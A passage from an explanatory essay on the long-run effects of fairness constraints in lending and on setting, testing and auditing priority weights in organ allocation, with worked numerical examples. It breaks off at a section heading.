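Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the 75-point gain and 150-point loss. They estimated the chance of repayment at each score separately for Black and white borrowers. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers made up 18% of the simulated population and white borrowers 82%.

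With a loss ratio of 4, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit-seeking did. With a loss ratio of 10, neither constraint caused a decline. A lender with that ratio lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 10/11, or about 91%, so it refuses many people whom a loan would help. It also loses more on every risky loan, so it chooses a lower common approval rate under demographic parity.

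The scores and defaults are real, but the researchers assumed the values of 75 and 150 for the effects of the loans. They also assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. They modeled only one round of lending, because over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the lender's choices. The experiment therefore shows that demographic parity can backfire with a realistic distribution of scores, but a bank can't use it to predict whether its own constraint will backfire.

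### Many rounds of decisions

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a Google simulation that repeats the lending problem for 100 steps, carrying each group's credit scores over from one step to the next. A lender constrained by equal opportunity sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximizing lender would. More of that group's members defaulted, and the credit gap grew wider than under the profit-maximizing lender, but the group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan concludes that the constraint could be better or worse for the group, depending on whether welfare means credit scores or access to loans.

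The simulation also showed that equal true positive rates at every step don't guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of each group's repayers in the first year and 90% in the second. Group 1 has 100 repayers in the first year and 300 in the second, and group 2 has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 80% of group 1's repayers and 60% of group 2's. An auditor could therefore find a gap even though the lender met the constraint every year.

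Two later simulations had broadly similar results. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a model with a fairness constraint narrowed the gap in approvals over several lending cycles, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without the constraint. *FairSense* (2025) reports that the long-run effect of a lending rule also depends on other parameters, including how much the bank gains or loses on each loan.

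Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, study where such a process ends up. In their model, a person is either qualified (able to repay, for example) or not, and the lender sees only a score. The lender's decision then affects the person's chance of being qualified in the next round. Acceptance might give people a "leg-up", because they gain resources or confidence, or it might reduce their motivation to become or stay qualified. If α is the share of a group that is qualified, then

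next α = g₀(1 − α) + g₁α

where g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and g₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified. If g₀ and g₁ are constant, α settles at g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀).

For example, suppose the lender accepts 80% of a group's qualified members and 20% of its unqualified members. An unqualified person has a 40% chance of becoming qualified after an acceptance and a 20% chance after a refusal. For a qualified person, the chances of staying qualified are 90% and 70%. The group settles at 63% qualified. If a constraint makes the lender accept 90% and 40% instead, the group settles at 70%. But if acceptance reduces motivation, so that the chances after acceptance and refusal trade places, the same change lowers the long-run share from 58% to 53%. (In the full model, the lender also adjusts its cutoffs as α changes.)

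Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups that have the same distribution of scores but respond differently to decisions. If the leg-up effect dominates, both constraints narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged. If the loss of motivation dominates, they widen the gap or leave it unchanged. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other. They also prove that when two groups would become equally qualified without any constraint, but equally qualified people in the two groups tend to have different scores, imposing either constraint leaves the groups unequally qualified.

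They also ran a simulation based on American credit scores, assuming that the leg-up effect dominates. When Black and white borrowers responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates, while equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, demographic parity backfired. The most important difference between the two models is probably what happens to someone who can't repay. In Liu and colleagues' model, that person defaults and loses 150 points, whereas in the leg-up model, getting the loan makes the same person more likely to be able to repay next time. A lender can investigate this by tracking its own defaulters, and the answer matters more than which constraint seems fairer in theory.

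Cutoffs alone may not be enough to make groups equal. In the leg-up example, the group settles at 40% if the lender refuses everyone and at 80% if it accepts everyone, so no lending rule could raise it to the level of a group that never falls below 85%. Improving people's chances directly, for instance by training borrowers, raises the long-run share in every case that Zhang and colleagues consider.

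### Limits on delayed harm

If a lender can predict how loans affect people, Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's mean score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit, rather than relying on equal approval rates. For the invented group A, the best approval rate is 40%, which raises the mean by 12 points and costs the lender 10 units per 100 members. With five members of B for each member of A, demographic parity costs the lender 80 units per 100 members of A and lowers A's mean by 4.5 points. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on accurate predictions.

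*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers an alternative for designers who have records but no model of their decisions' effects. Its algorithm, ELF (for "Enforcing Long-term Fairness"), needs past decisions and a later measurement for each person, such as the savings rate two years after a loan application. The designer sets a floor for a group's average later outcome, for instance the average under the current model, and a tolerance δ. ELF guarantees at most a δ probability of returning a model that falls below the floor. If it can't find a model that passes its test, it returns "No Solution Found".

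ELF uses one part of the records to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. Because the outcomes in the records followed from the old model's decisions, ELF multiplies each one by

(new model's chance of making the recorded decision) / (old model's chance of making it)

Suppose the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time and the candidate model would approve 80%. The outcome of each approval counts 1.6 times and the outcome of each refusal 0.4 times. ELF uses these weighted outcomes to calculate a cautious estimate of the group's average under the candidate model, and returns that model only if the estimate is above the floor.

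The method therefore requires the old model to have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A bank that has always refused people below a fixed cutoff has no record of what a loan does for them, so ELF can't estimate whether a lower cutoff would help. The bank would first have to approve some of these people at random. The guarantee also assumes that the world hasn't changed since the bank collected the data. This is a serious limitation when each outcome takes two years to measure, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge.

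ELF was tested on American foster-care records, with a model that predicts whether a young person will have a full-time job after leaving care. Average later outcomes had to be no worse than under the old model for either Black or White youth, with a tolerance of 10% for each group. Over 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke this requirement. Algorithms with static constraints, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, always broke it for at least one group. ELF's caution made its models less accurate. With 1,000 records, they were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the others. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model in 91% of trials.

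The later outcomes were synthetic, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks. In the main experiment, each outcome was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for no job) plus a small random amount. The requirement therefore amounted to predicting a job for each race at least as often as the old model did, and the competing algorithms had no information about this requirement. The test supports ELF's guarantee but doesn't show how static constraints affect real people.

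### Learning with long-run goals

ELF evaluates a model using one later measurement per person. Reinforcement learning can account for longer-term effects because the software tries out policies in a simulated environment and adjusts them to increase the total reward over many steps. The designer can include fairness in that reward.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints to the repeated decisions of a simulated lender with 24,000 potential borrowers, half of them men and half women. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. Members of a group apply more often if the group is wealthier or has recently had many approvals, so a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying. The table gives results, averaged over ten runs, for a learner that takes these reactions into account.

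| Goal in addition to profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Reduce the gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Reduce the gap in mean wealth | 4.91 | 47 |
| Raise the sum of the groups' mean wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 |
| Raise the poorer group's mean wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 |

Under the equal-opportunity goal in the second row, the lender soon approved repayers in both groups at nearly equal rates. The fairness penalty then stopped having any effect, and the lender went back to pursuing profit. Men, who started out wealthier and applied more, ended up with four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at around 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. A penalty on the wealth gap kept having an effect because the gap tended to reopen, and nearly everyone received a loan at some point. This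 penalty cost the lender about a third of the maximum profit.

Palit and colleagues conclude that fairness goals should concern outcomes, but their results support only some outcome goals. The goals in the last two rows concern outcomes, but both led to a larger gap than profit-seeking did. Under the goal of raising the poorer group's wealth, women's wealth grew about ten times as much as men's. The goal of raising the lower of the two true positive rates, which concerns decisions, gave an average gap of only 208 with a profit of 6.71 million. However, the gap's standard deviation between runs was 1,329, so the average means little.

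The simulator also favors generous lending because borrowers lose nothing when they default. Lending to nearly everyone can't hurt anyone in this model, but it could lower a group's scores if each default took 150 points off the borrower's score. These results don't show whether penalizing the wealth gap would still work best if defaults hurt borrowers.

A lender learns whether people repay only if it approves them, so its decisions can look fair in its data but be unfair across the whole population. In the simulations of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), existing fairness-aware learners failed for this reason and behaved like an ordinary profit-seeking learner. The paper's method, SELLF, was as fair as a learner that could see everyone's true ability to repay. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes the goal of "qualification gain parity", which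 requires the average gain in qualification over time to be equal across groups. This would prevent one group from falling further behind, but it wouldn't close an existing gap. If 40% of one group and 60% of another are qualified, and both shares rise by ten points, the gap is still 20 points.

By 2026, researchers had methods that outperformed static constraints in simulation, but the simulations differed on how decisions affect people. None of the studies above followed real borrowers under a long-run fairness goal.

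### Whether a constraint is owed regardless of its effects

People who see priority weights as rules of treatment may object to judging a constraint by its later effects. If a lender holds women to a stricter standard and so refuses a woman who would have repaid her loan, she has a complaint about the refusal itself. Telling her that the average woman's credit score will be higher in ten years doesn't answer it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, discusses many moral reasons for objecting to differences between groups, and a reason such as equal respect doesn't depend on what happens later. But *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* points out that the behavior of an allocation policy also depends on its effects on people, the incentives it creates and the feedback from its own decisions, all of which we miss if we look only at who gets approved.

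The objection is more convincing for equal opportunity than for demographic parity. Equal opportunity protects people who would repay, and for them the loan is a benefit. Demographic parity can require loans to people with a 40% chance of repaying, who lose an average of 60 credit score points, and it's hard to see how a lender could owe someone a loan that will probably hurt them. But a credit score isn't the same as welfare. Someone who needs a car to get to work may reasonably accept the risk, and may resent a lender who refuses in order to protect their score.

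Even if both groups are owed equal approval rates, that doesn't determine what the rate should be. In the invented example, with five members of B for each member of A, the most profitable equal rate is 90%, which lowers A's scores. An equal rate of 40% would also satisfy demographic parity and would raise A's mean score by 12 points. But group B would lose more than half of its loans, and its mean score would rise by about 26 points less than at 90%.

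A designer can also combine ELF's limit on delayed harm with static constraints. Weber and colleagues explain how, though they haven't tested the combination. If the algorithm then returns "No Solution Found", the designer can't tell whether the requirements conflict or the algorithm had too little data. A committee that wants both requirements should therefore agree in advance which one it would relax.

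## Setting weights from the outcomes wanted

Just as a lender can aim directly at borrowers' later credit scores, a committee can set priority weights by agreeing on what should happen to each group and then working back to the weights. This takes five steps:

1. State the target outcomes for each group.
2. Model who arrives, who leaves, who can use which resource, and how hospitals and patients will react.
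3. Search for weights that meet the targets.
4. Test those weights under changed conditions.
5. Decide in advance what will trigger a new search.

A hospital shouldn't be able to meet a target by relabeling patients. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of American heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the waiting list for reasons other than transplant or death. Hospitals recorded more than a third of these people as too sick and nearly a third as "Other". If the target counts only deaths on the list, removing a dying patient improves the figures, so the target should also count removals for severe illness.

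Some weights should not be set by the search. In a survey about heart allocation, respondents gave former living donors a weight of 13.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this weight should apparently be zero for a fixed group of patients, although a positive weight could encourage more people to donate. On the treatment view, however, former donors receive priority in return for their donation. A committee that holds this view should set the weight by hand and search only for the others.

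### The two-class list in reverse

The lottery model of an overloaded list is simple enough to solve backwards. Suppose 50 people join each of two classes every year, and the committee wants the favored class to be twice as likely to get an organ. If S organs arrive each year and none go to waste, the two chances have to be S/75 and S/150. The ratio of the weights equals the ratio of the odds in this model, so

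weight ratio = (150 − S) / (75 − S)

The last column of the table shows a similar-sounding target, that favored patients should be half as likely to leave without an organ.

| Organs a year | Weight for twice the chance of an organ | Ratio of chances if the weight stays at 4 | Weight for half the chance of leaving without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.9 | none |
| 40 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 50 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |
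| 60 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 70 | 16 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 75 | none | 1.4 | 2.5 |

No finite weight meets the first target when there are 75 or more organs. With 75, meeting it would require giving organs to all 50 favored patients and 25 less favored ones, and any further organ could only go to another less favored patient or be wasted. The British liver list, with about 76 transplants for every 100 people who join, is already at this level. A committee there would do better to set targets for waiting times or deaths.

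To keep an outcome fixed as supply changes, the committee therefore usually has to change the weight, and the direction depends on how it words the target. As supply grows, it has to raise the weight to keep favored patients twice as likely as others to get an organ, but lower it to keep them half as likely to go without. It can keep the weight constant only if the target is a ratio between the two groups' odds of getting an organ.

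The weight also depends on the mix of people joining and on how fast they leave. With 50 organs, a weight of 3.25 is enough for the first target if the favored class makes up 80 of the 100 arrivals. If the classes arrive in equal numbers but favored patients die or drop out twice as fast as the others, the weight has to be 8.

### Optimizing the lung score

Real scores have too many components for a formula to give the weights, so designers search for them by computer. Committees used to pick weights, simulate the results and try again. They went through more than 30 options this way during the decade they spent on the kidney rules. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard that reverses this process for lungs. Users enter target outcomes, and within seconds the software returns the six weights of the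 composite allocation score.

In one version of the problem, the software minimizes deaths subject to limits on other outcomes. The gap in transplant rates can be at most 0.36 transplants per patient-year between any two age groups, 0.38 between the sexes, 0.32 between height groups and 0.12 between blood types. The median distance that lungs travel can be at most 167 nautical miles, and young children must get at least 3.96 transplants per patient-year. Each limit equals the value under the old rules, so the new score had to do at least as well on every one of these outcomes. The committee could tighten one limit in small steps and see how many extra deaths would result from each step.

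Running a full simulation for every candidate set of weights would be far too slow. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, a longer companion paper by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes a faster method. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and simulated each one 20 times. They then fitted a simple function, made of straight-line pieces, to each of 47 outcomes. The software uses these functions instead of the simulator to search for weights. On sets of weights held back from the fitting, the functions explained between 85% and 99% of the variation in the simulated outcomes.

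If no weights meet all the targets, the software looks for the weights with the smallest total miss. It measures each miss as a fraction of that outcome's range across the 10,000 samples, and users can make some misses count more than others. This brings back a value judgment that the method was supposed to make explicit. By default, missing a target by a tenth of the outcome's range counts the same for children as for distance, and a committee should decide whether it agrees.

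The researchers also used the search to find how much weight to put on being under 18, which would have been hard to do by trial and error. For each possible weight, they looked for the combination of other weights that would be worst for children. Even in this worst case, a weight of about 10% kept young children's transplant rate at its old level, and the rate leveled off once the weight reached 15% to 20%. An informal analysis had suggested a weight of 30%. The committee chose 20%, knowing that, at least in the simulator, its later decisions about the other weights couldn't push the rate below its old level.

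For placement efficiency, the committee chose 10% because lower weights made lungs travel farther without preventing many more deaths. The simulated median distance at that weight was about 175 nautical miles, close to the old level. The actual median in the first three months was 344, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Papalexopoulos and colleagues had warned that predictions get worse for policies whose outcomes are far from current ones. They considered the 10% weight safe because the predicted distance barely changed, but that prediction was itself wrong.

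The error may have arisen because the simulator used patients and donors from 2009 to 2011 and assumed that hospitals would keep accepting offers as before. The simulated policy may also have differed from the final score in its other weights. The close fit of the functions shows only that they match the simulator, not that the simulator is accurate. They would have fit just as closely if the simulator had ignored blood type, as the official lung simulator did. The forecast for deaths was more accurate. The researchers predicted a fall of about 20% and the official registry about 40%, and removals for death or severe illness fell by 26% in the first six months.

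### Replaying past match runs

To test the 2023 blood type correction, analysts used a replay, which is faster than a simulation. They took the match runs from March 9 to July 1 of that year and re-ranked the candidates under each proposed curve. Swanner explains that they assumed a hospital would accept the lung at the same position as before, so if the twelfth candidate had received the lung, in the replay the lung went to whoever was now twelfth.

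The replay reflected hospitals' behavior under the new score, which the simulator's older data could not. Both methods predicted that type O patients would be less urgent when they got their lungs. The replay also predicted that the median distance would rise from 359 to 409 nautical miles, though Swanner notes that the latter figure may be too high if hospitals turn down some distant lungs.

The main weakness of a replay is that it holds the pool fixed. On the lottery list with 50 organs a year, a new weight of 4 gives the favored class 80% of the organs at first but only two-thirds in the long run. A replay would show 80% in every run. A committee that wanted a ratio of 2 to 1 and relied on the replay would choose a weight of 2, and after several years the ratio would be only 1.4 to 1. A replay is a reasonable forecast of the first few months, but designers need a simulation for anything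 later.

### Turning constraints into points or prices

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2013), in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, proposed an earlier method for deriving an ordinary point system from fairness constraints. The designer chooses the constraints and the criteria for awarding points, and the method calculates the points from data.

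A small example shows how a constraint can become a number of points. Four organs are available. The patients in group A would gain 10, 9, 8 and 7 years from one, and those in group B would gain 8.5, 6, 5 and 4. To maximize total years, the allocator picks the patients who would gain 10, 9, 8.5 and 8, so group B gets one organ. If group B must get two, the last organ goes to the patient who gains 6 years instead of the one who gains 8, which lowers the total by two years. Giving everyone in group B a bonus of 3 years, or any other number between 2 and 4, produces the same allocation without the constraint.

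Hospitals then see only a list of points, which is easy to publish and apply. But the bonus is fitted to the records used to set it. If the second and third patients in group B would gain 7.5 and 7 years, the same bonus of 3 would give the group three organs instead of two.

Adjusting the bonus after every decision avoids this problem. Suppose group B should get 40% of the organs. Whenever an organ goes to group A, group B's bonus rises by 0.2 years, and whenever one goes to group B, the bonus falls by 0.3 years. The bonus can hold steady only if group B gets 40%, since 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3. Nobody has to forecast the supply of organs or the mix of patients.

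Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2021), in *Regularized Online Allocation Problems*, develop a much more general method of this kind, whose objective can include a term for fairness or for spreading the load evenly. They prove that it has low regret, meaning its total falls only slightly short of what the best plan in hindsight would have achieved. They leave arrival patterns that change over time to future work, although coping with change is much of the method's appeal.

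Updating the bonus after each allocation also requires quick feedback. The allocator can record at once which group got an organ, but it may take years to learn whether someone who joined the waiting list today will ever get one. By then it would have adjusted the bonus thousands of times. Two equally ill patients, one scored on Monday and the other on Thursday, could also get different scores only because of who got the organs in between, which would be hard to explain to either of them.

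### Behavior as part of the model

All these methods depend on what hospitals do with an offer. In the 2025 heart simulator, Anagnostides and colleagues used 756,299 past examples to predict the probability p that a hospital would accept a given heart for a given patient. They then replaced p with p^α, where an α of 1 leaves hospitals' behavior unchanged. If α is 0.5, a 10% chance of acceptance becomes 32%, and if it is 0, hospitals accept every offer. Lowering α from 1 to 0 raised the life-years gained under the myopic policy by about 23%, more than ten times the gain from potentials.

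A ban on refusals might achieve much less than the simulator predicts. The simulator scores each transplant using its own survival predictions, so if a surgeon turns down a heart for a reason that isn't in the records, it counts the refusal as a loss. But refusals clearly matter for setting weights. In the lottery, if a refused organ goes to another draw, a class's effective weight is its number of tickets multiplied by its acceptance rate. If hospitals accept half the offers for favored patients and all the offers for other patients, a weight of 4 works like a weight of 2.

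Doctors can also change a patient's class. The 2018 American heart transplant rules base a patient's status partly on treatment. A temporary balloon pump in the aorta qualifies a patient for status 2 of 6, while a durable implanted pump leads only to status 4. After the rules took effect, the share of patients with a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues note that balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs.

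The two-class list shows why such escalation is hard to stop. Suppose doctors move patients up until the favored class makes up 80 of every 100 arrivals instead of 50. With a weight of 4 and 50 organs, the favored class's chance then falls to 56% and the other class's to 24%, as calculated earlier. Moving a patient up still more than doubles that patient's chance, so each doctor has as much reason to do it as before. The same number of patients get an organ, but more patients bear the risks of the treatment.

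Anagnostides and colleagues accept that doctors sometimes move a patient up to correct a mistake in the rules, as a clinician who finds the tiers crude might argue. They recommend relying less on features that doctors control and auditing a random sample of cases, with a penalty if a review board finds no medical reason for the device. A designer who expects some escalation anyway should include it in the simulation and fit the weights to the larger favored class.

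Exceptions are a more open way to correct a score. Hospitals requested exceptions for 38 registrations in the three months before the 2023 lung change and for 120 in the three months after. HRSA notes that the new system allows exceptions for several factors at once, so hospitals had more to request. Even so, the search for weights did not account for scores that hospitals would later negotiate.

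Exceptions also complicate later changes to the weights, because hospitals requested them under the old weights. For the blood type correction, Swanner describes a rule that kept approved exceptions but used the newly calculated score if it was higher, so patients didn't get extra points twice for the same disadvantage. The system withdrew pending requests, and hospitals could resubmit them.

Behavior can change even when the weights don't. The organizations that place organs came under closer monitoring for waste from 2021, and the share of kidneys they placed out of sequence rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. After federal scrutiny of the practice began in 2025, the share fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. A simulator that perfectly reproduced 2023 behavior would have been out of date by then.

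### Testing the weights and deciding when to refit

Before adopting weights, designers should vary the assumptions one at a time and check how much the outcomes change. On the two-class list, a weight of 4 keeps the ratio of chances between 1.7 and 2.3 if supply stays within 20% of 50 organs, and a committee might accept that range. A weight of 16, fitted to a supply of 70, is more sensitive to supply. If supply falls to 60, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.8.

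Designers can get more test cases from a short record by shuffling it, as Zilberstein and colleagues did to train their heart policies. They kept the number of donors in each artificial month between the lowest and highest they had seen in any period of that length. A stress test should go beyond that range, since a new rule or a new source of organs could push the number of donors outside it.

The monitoring plan for the lung correction set a review after three months and then one a year for three years. It listed nine measures, including waiting times and removals by blood type, but no level at which the committee had to act. The committee had acted quickly without such a threshold the first time, when the fall in type O transplants was large. It received the worrying three-month report on July 13, 2023, and the corrected curve took effect 76 days later, after a two-week public comment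 period. With a smaller change, a committee could argue for months about whether the figures were bad enough to act on.

A threshold for supply can give an earlier warning than one for outcomes, which take years to settle. Suppose the committee on the two-class list will tolerate a ratio between 1.75 and 2.25. With a weight of 4, it should refit if long-run supply falls below about 42 organs per 100 arrivals or rises above about 59.

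Outcomes are also noisy. With 50 people joining each class in a year, chance would put that year's ratio outside the committee's range more than half the time, even if the weight was exactly right. With 1,500 in each class, this would happen less than 1% of the time. A committee that refits the weight whenever a small class has a bad year will mostly be reacting to noise.

Refitting can change behavior again, which makes the new weights wrong too. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a result that, under certain assumptions, repeatedly refitting a model to the data its own rules produce will converge. A committee can check for convergence by seeing whether each refit changes the weights less than the last.

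### Stable weights or moving ones

People can learn stable weights, plan around them and check whether the allocator applied them. The lung committee valued this stability in 2023. Its leaders compared 11 ways of giving points before it settled on a curve based on donors' blood types. Some of the 11 used the number of candidates listed per compatible donor, so they would have changed with the waiting list. But outcomes change even under stable weights, as the table for a weight of 4 shows, and patients may care more about their chance of getting an organ than about the weight.

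Anagnostides and colleagues argue that better results can outweigh legibility. Kidney exchanges, for example, replaced simple rules with matching algorithms that clinicians can't follow, because the results were better. The comparison only partly fits, because although the American exchange's search for matches is complicated, its points are public and rarely change. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that people who don't understand or trust a system may go back to gaming it.

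A committee can get much of the benefit of both by publishing the rule that sets the weight. On the two-class list, it could recalculate (150 − S) / (75 − S) every January, with S as the average supply over the previous three years. It would have to cap the result, perhaps at 6, because the formula grows without limit as supply approaches 75. Patients would know the weights for the whole year, and anyone could check the arithmetic. The formula should use only inputs that hospitals can't easily influence. If it used the number of exceptions or balloon pumps, hospitals could change the weights.

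## Judging a system's values from its record

When the rule for setting weights isn't published, an auditor may have only a log of who got what, and must infer the system's values from it. The obvious method, comparing how groups fared, can give badly wrong answers. On the two-class list, favored patients always have a weight of 4, but an auditor who compared the classes' chances of an organ would infer a weight of 3.5 with 10 organs a year, 2 with 50 and 1.13 with 90. If supply had grown over the years, the committee would seem to have gradually given up most of its preference for the favored class.

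A system with equal weights can also look biased. Suppose 200 type A and 200 type O patients are waiting at any time, and 50 type A and 50 type O kidneys arrive in a year. Type A patients can use either type of kidney, but type O patients can use only type O. If the allocator picks at random among the patients who can use each kidney, type A patients get all the type A kidneys and about half of the type O ones, or about 75 in total, and type O patients get about 25. The implied weight of a type A patient is then about three times that of a type O patient, although the allocator weights them equally.

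### Reconstructing each decision

To avoid these errors, the auditor first has to reconstruct the choice set for each decision, meaning everyone who could have received that organ at that moment. Besides the recipients, the log has to include the people who were passed over, the data behind their scores, any exceptions, and the version of the rules in force.

The auditor then compares only people who competed for the same organ. In the kidney example, this removes the 50 type A kidneys, which no type O patient could use. Each group got 25 of the remaining kidneys and had the same number of people waiting, so the implied weight is 1.

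If the allocator is a lottery, the auditor can estimate a weight by dividing each class's organs by the number of its members in the choice sets. On the two-class list with 50 organs a year, 167 favored patients receive 33.3 organs and 333 others receive 16.7, which is 0.2 and 0.05 organs per person, a ratio of 4. The ratio is also 4 with 10 or 90 organs a year.

A ranking reveals less, because each decision only sets a limit on a weight. Suppose the system ranks people by years of waiting plus a fixed bonus for children. If a child who has waited one year beats an adult who has waited three, the bonus is at least two years. If an adult who has waited six years beats a child who has waited one, the bonus is at most five. Any number between two and five fits this log, so the auditor should report the range.

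Weights act directly only on the ranking, and a gap between groups can arise at any of these stages:

| Stage | What an auditor could mistake for a preference |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Doctors refer fewer people from one group, so they never appear in the log |
| Compatibility | One group can use fewer of the organs that arrive |
| Ranking | None: this is where the weights apply |
| Acceptance | Hospitals decline more offers for one group, or someone skips its members |
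| Departure | One group's members die or drop out sooner |

In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argue for auditing the whole chain of decisions, because even perfect components don't guarantee a system that reflects the intended values. They cite a child welfare agency that introduced a more accurate model for flagging high-risk cases. Caseworkers overrode the model more often than was justified, so an audit of the model alone would have missed the effect of those overrides on outcomes.

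Next, the auditor reruns the log with altered weights and counts how many decisions change. If removing the children's bonus changes only 2 of 500 decisions, the log contains very little evidence about the bonus, however large it is. Like the replays of lung match runs, a rerun shows only the immediate effects of changing the weights.

The report should put findings about decisions next to findings about outcomes. For the kidney example, it would include these:

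| | Type A | Type O |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys received, of the 50 that both groups could use | 25 | 25 |
| Kidneys received, of all 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 37.5 | 12.5 |

A committee that saw only the first row wouldn't know that type O patients get transplants at a third of the rate, while one that saw only the last row might blame the results on a preference the allocator doesn't have and look for the problem in the weights.

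### Comparing two versions of the rules

When a committee changes a weight, the auditor can compare the periods before and after the change. Ideally, a trial would randomly assign patients to the old or new rules. Lyden and colleagues studied the 2023 lung correction by imitating such a trial, an approach called target trial emulation.

In a real trial, follow-up would start when a patient was assigned to a set of rules. The researchers therefore started each patient's follow-up on the day the patient joined the list or the day the period began, whichever was later. They adjusted only for characteristics measured on that day, because patients who wait longer under a bad rule become sicker, and adjusting for that later sickness would hide some of the rule's effect. The 938 patients who were still waiting when the rules changed counted in both periods, so the researchers calculated the uncertainty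 by resampling whole patients, not separate records.

The number of donors also changed between the periods, which could make a new rule seem to help or hurt everyone. To remove this effect, Lyden and colleagues applied the later transplant rates to the earlier patients, then multiplied every rate by the same constant so that the predicted number of transplants matched the earlier total.

For example, suppose there are 100 type O and 100 type A patients, none of whom die. A patient with a transplant rate of r has a 1 − e^(−r) chance of getting an organ during the period.

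| | Type O: rate, transplants | Type A: rate, transplants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 0.5, 39 | 1.0, 63 | 103 |
| New rules, with more donors | 0.8, 55 | 1.2, 70 | 125 |
| New rules, rates multiplied by 0.73 | 0.58, 44 | 0.88, 58 | 103 |

Without the scaling, both groups seem to gain. With it, the new rules move about five transplants from type A to type O.

The scaling assumes that the new rules didn't change the total, for instance by causing more organs to go to waste. The estimated shift in deaths is less direct than the shift in transplants, because the final model of death rates left out blood type. The predicted fall in type O deaths therefore comes entirely from the change in transplant rates.

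This design measures the effect of a rule change, not the system's values. After the correction, type O candidates' transplant rate was still about half of the earlier type A rate, although the score gave type O more blood type points than any other type. An auditor who inferred the score's priorities from that rate would wrongly conclude that it disfavored type O.

### Separating benefit from preference

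Even a fair comparison within a choice set leaves an ambiguity. Suppose an allocator gives a treatment to someone who would gain ten years instead of someone who would gain four. It may be favoring the first person, or it may be maximizing total years. The choice is consistent with any weight on the first person above 0.4 times the weight on the second.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for separating the two explanations. They model the value that a policy places on treating household i as

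w_i × (b_1 × Δv_i1 + b_2 × Δv_i2 + … + a)

where w_i is the household's weight, Δv_i1 is the treatment's effect on its first outcome (such as consumption), b_1 is the importance of that outcome, and a is a fixed value for being treated at all. The researchers first estimate the effects. They then look for the weights that make the observed ranking most likely, treating it as a series of choices among the households not yet ranked. This is the same kind of model as Bradley-Terry, with the benefits included.

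They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. The program had randomly assigned 506 villages to start early or late, which let the researchers estimate who benefited most. Its poverty score ranked indigenous households well ahead of otherwise similar ones, by 0.61 on the model's logarithmic scale. But indigenous households also benefited much more. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that the program gave them a weight of about 0.84, compared with 1 for other households. A policy that weighted everyone equally would have ranked them even further ahead, by 1.99.

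Larger benefits explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but whether the program valued them slightly less or slightly more than others depends on the auditor's modeling choices. Their estimated weight rises slightly above 1 if the model measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if it uses only households' eligibility instead of the full ranking. If the model leaves out consumption, the weights stay close to what the ranking alone suggests.

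The method also needs at least one characteristic that affects how much people benefit but that officials had no reason to favor. Björkegren and colleagues used detailed household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without such a characteristic, an auditor could explain any ranking by favoritism alone. Household composition doesn't meet this requirement if it also indicates a hardship that officials cared about but nobody recorded.

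An implied weight also may not be what anyone intended, because officials may have been wrong about who would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues suggest using the method as a "value audit", showing officials the implied weights so they can change the policy. A revised PROGRESA score from 2003, for example, implied a weight of about 1.06 on indigenous households, close to the 1.07 that Mexican residents gave in a 2023 survey.

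Organ allocation is harder to audit this way. The basic method assumes that treating each person costs the same, which was nearly true of PROGRESA's payments. But an organ given to one person can't go to anyone else, so how much is lost by giving it depends on who else will need it later.

### Reading a far-sighted system as myopic

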